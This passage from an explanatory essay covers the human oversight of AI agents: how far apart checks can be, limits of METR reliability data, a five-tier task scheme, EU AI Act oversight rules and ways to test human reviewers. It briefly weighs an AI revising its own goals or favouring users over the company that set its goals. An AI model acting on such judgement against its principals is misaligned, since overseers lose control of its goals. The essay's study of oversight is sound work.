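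A single value of p would then be wrong for almost every task. METR found a similar split when it tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Frequent checks would be mostly wasted on the tasks where it always succeeded and might not help on those where it always failed.

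Estimates from short tasks can also be too optimistic for long ones. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In all four, the models were less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared, when asked for the longer version. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt.

Benchmarks can mislead in the same direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work. A team that relied on the benchmark for such work would place its checks 33 times too far apart. The ratio is rough because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of model capability. Even METR's direct measurements are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check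 of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make a model's horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

The data are weakest at the high reliability that dangerous tasks require. METR publishes no 99% horizons, and METR (2026) estimated that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, of which far fewer than 1% could be faulty.

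### Five kinds of task

A fixed interval between checks makes sense only for some work, so Li and colleagues sort tasks into five tiers by how easily someone can verify the output, how far errors can spread, whether people disagree about the goal, and whether someone has to answer for the result.

| Tier | Examples | Where outside information or judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Checking a proof, compiling code | People review the specification and the checking program beforehand |
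| 2. Statistically auditable | Recommending products, sorting content | People design and carry out regular audits of samples |
| 3. Long and open-ended | Coding for hours, running automated operations | Checkpoints, checks before irreversible actions, and automatic safeguards |
| 4. Setting goals | Choosing a research agenda or defining a product | The principal decides, with analysis and advice from AI |
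| 5. Accountable sign-off | Medical sign-off, judicial decisions | A person who must answer for the decision approves it |

One project can involve several tiers. A program can test whether a coding agent's software compiles, while people audit a sample of its wider behaviour and review long stretches of work at checkpoints. If the customer hasn't decided what the software is for, someone must also decide that. The tiers are easier to apply than the formula because they don't require a value for p, but they depend on ratings of only high, medium or low, which two teams could easily assign differently for the same task.

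### Who may change the goal

Li and colleagues say that software can take over a check once someone has validated it, and that checks can be further apart as agents become more reliable. But they argue that the authority to set and revise goals has to stay with people or institutions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour at the company, where agents carry out research tasks but people set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

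This is a normative claim, and neither the citation example nor the spacing formula supports it. If a monitor lacks a fact about the world, that can show that it needs more information, but it can't show who is entitled to change a goal. Li and colleagues treat authority as a separate, normative question.

Their argument is also partly true by definition, because it covers only AI systems that serve human purposes. If serving human purposes means pursuing goals people have authorised, then people have to authorise those goals. The claim becomes harder to interpret when people delegate. A company could give an AI system permission to revise its own goals whenever it saw a good reason. The authority would still come from the company's directors, but nobody would have judged any of the new goals. If that counts as human authority, the requirement excludes very little; if it doesn't, designers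 need to limit how much a principal may delegate.

Another objection is that the principal may be a poor judge. Li and colleagues distinguish the principal from the beneficiaries, the people whose interests the system should serve. A company that sets a chatbot's goals may care more about revenue than about users, and an AI system might sometimes weigh the users' interests more fairly than the company does. Li and colleagues leave it to society to judge whether a principal's standards are legitimate.

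An AI system's good judgement doesn't by itself make anyone accountable for its decisions. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after travelling, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument. An AI system that judges well may deserve a strong advisory role, but people harmed by its decisions still need someone to hold responsible.

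### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and stop it, among other things. The article doesn't specify how often they must check the system or what minimum share of errors they must catch.

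The requirement does not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

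Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that people often can't do the oversight such policies require, so requiring human review can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. A law can require a stop button and a trained overseer, but the overseer may still not notice when to press the button. Li and colleagues add that an overseer without enough evidence, time or power may simply take the blame when something goes wrong.

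A meta-analysis of 106 experiments gives some support to this criticism. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a reviewer to a system that already outperforms people could therefore lower its accuracy. But at Meta, reviewers and an automatic judge did better together than either did alone, so not every combination fails. The meta-analysis also measured overall performance, while a safety check may be worth having to catch a few rare, serious errors, even if it makes ordinary decisions slightly worse.

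### Testing the reviewers

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from drug development for validating AI agents used in clinical trials, treats human review as something that itself needs testing. The team, who mostly work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA and the research company IQVIA, drew on 113 sources and 18 expert interviews.

Organisations using VITAL first assess the risk of a task without counting any safeguards, so they can't call it low-risk merely because a person will look at the result. They consider how much the agent can do alone, whether its actions are reversible, how easily people can trace its work, and what could happen to patients. They have to include actions the agent could take if its controls failed, not just the ones it is supposed to take. They then count human review as a control, which they have to test as part of the whole workflow.

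The whole workflow matters because each part can work while the result is wrong. Burugupalli and colleagues describe an agent that correctly notices that a trial is recruiting too few patients, but blames the hospitals when the real cause is the rules on who may take part. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation to replace some hospitals may be unable to spot the error. A test of the review would therefore have to include such mistakes and the evidence the reviewer would normally see.

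An organisation could plant errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, in segments of different lengths, then count how many its reviewers correct and how often they spoil correct work. This would replace the assumed 99% with a measured rate. To be 95% confident that reviewers catch at least 99% of errors, the organisation would need to see them catch about 300 planted errors in a row. To show with the same confidence that they catch at least 90%, it would need only 29.
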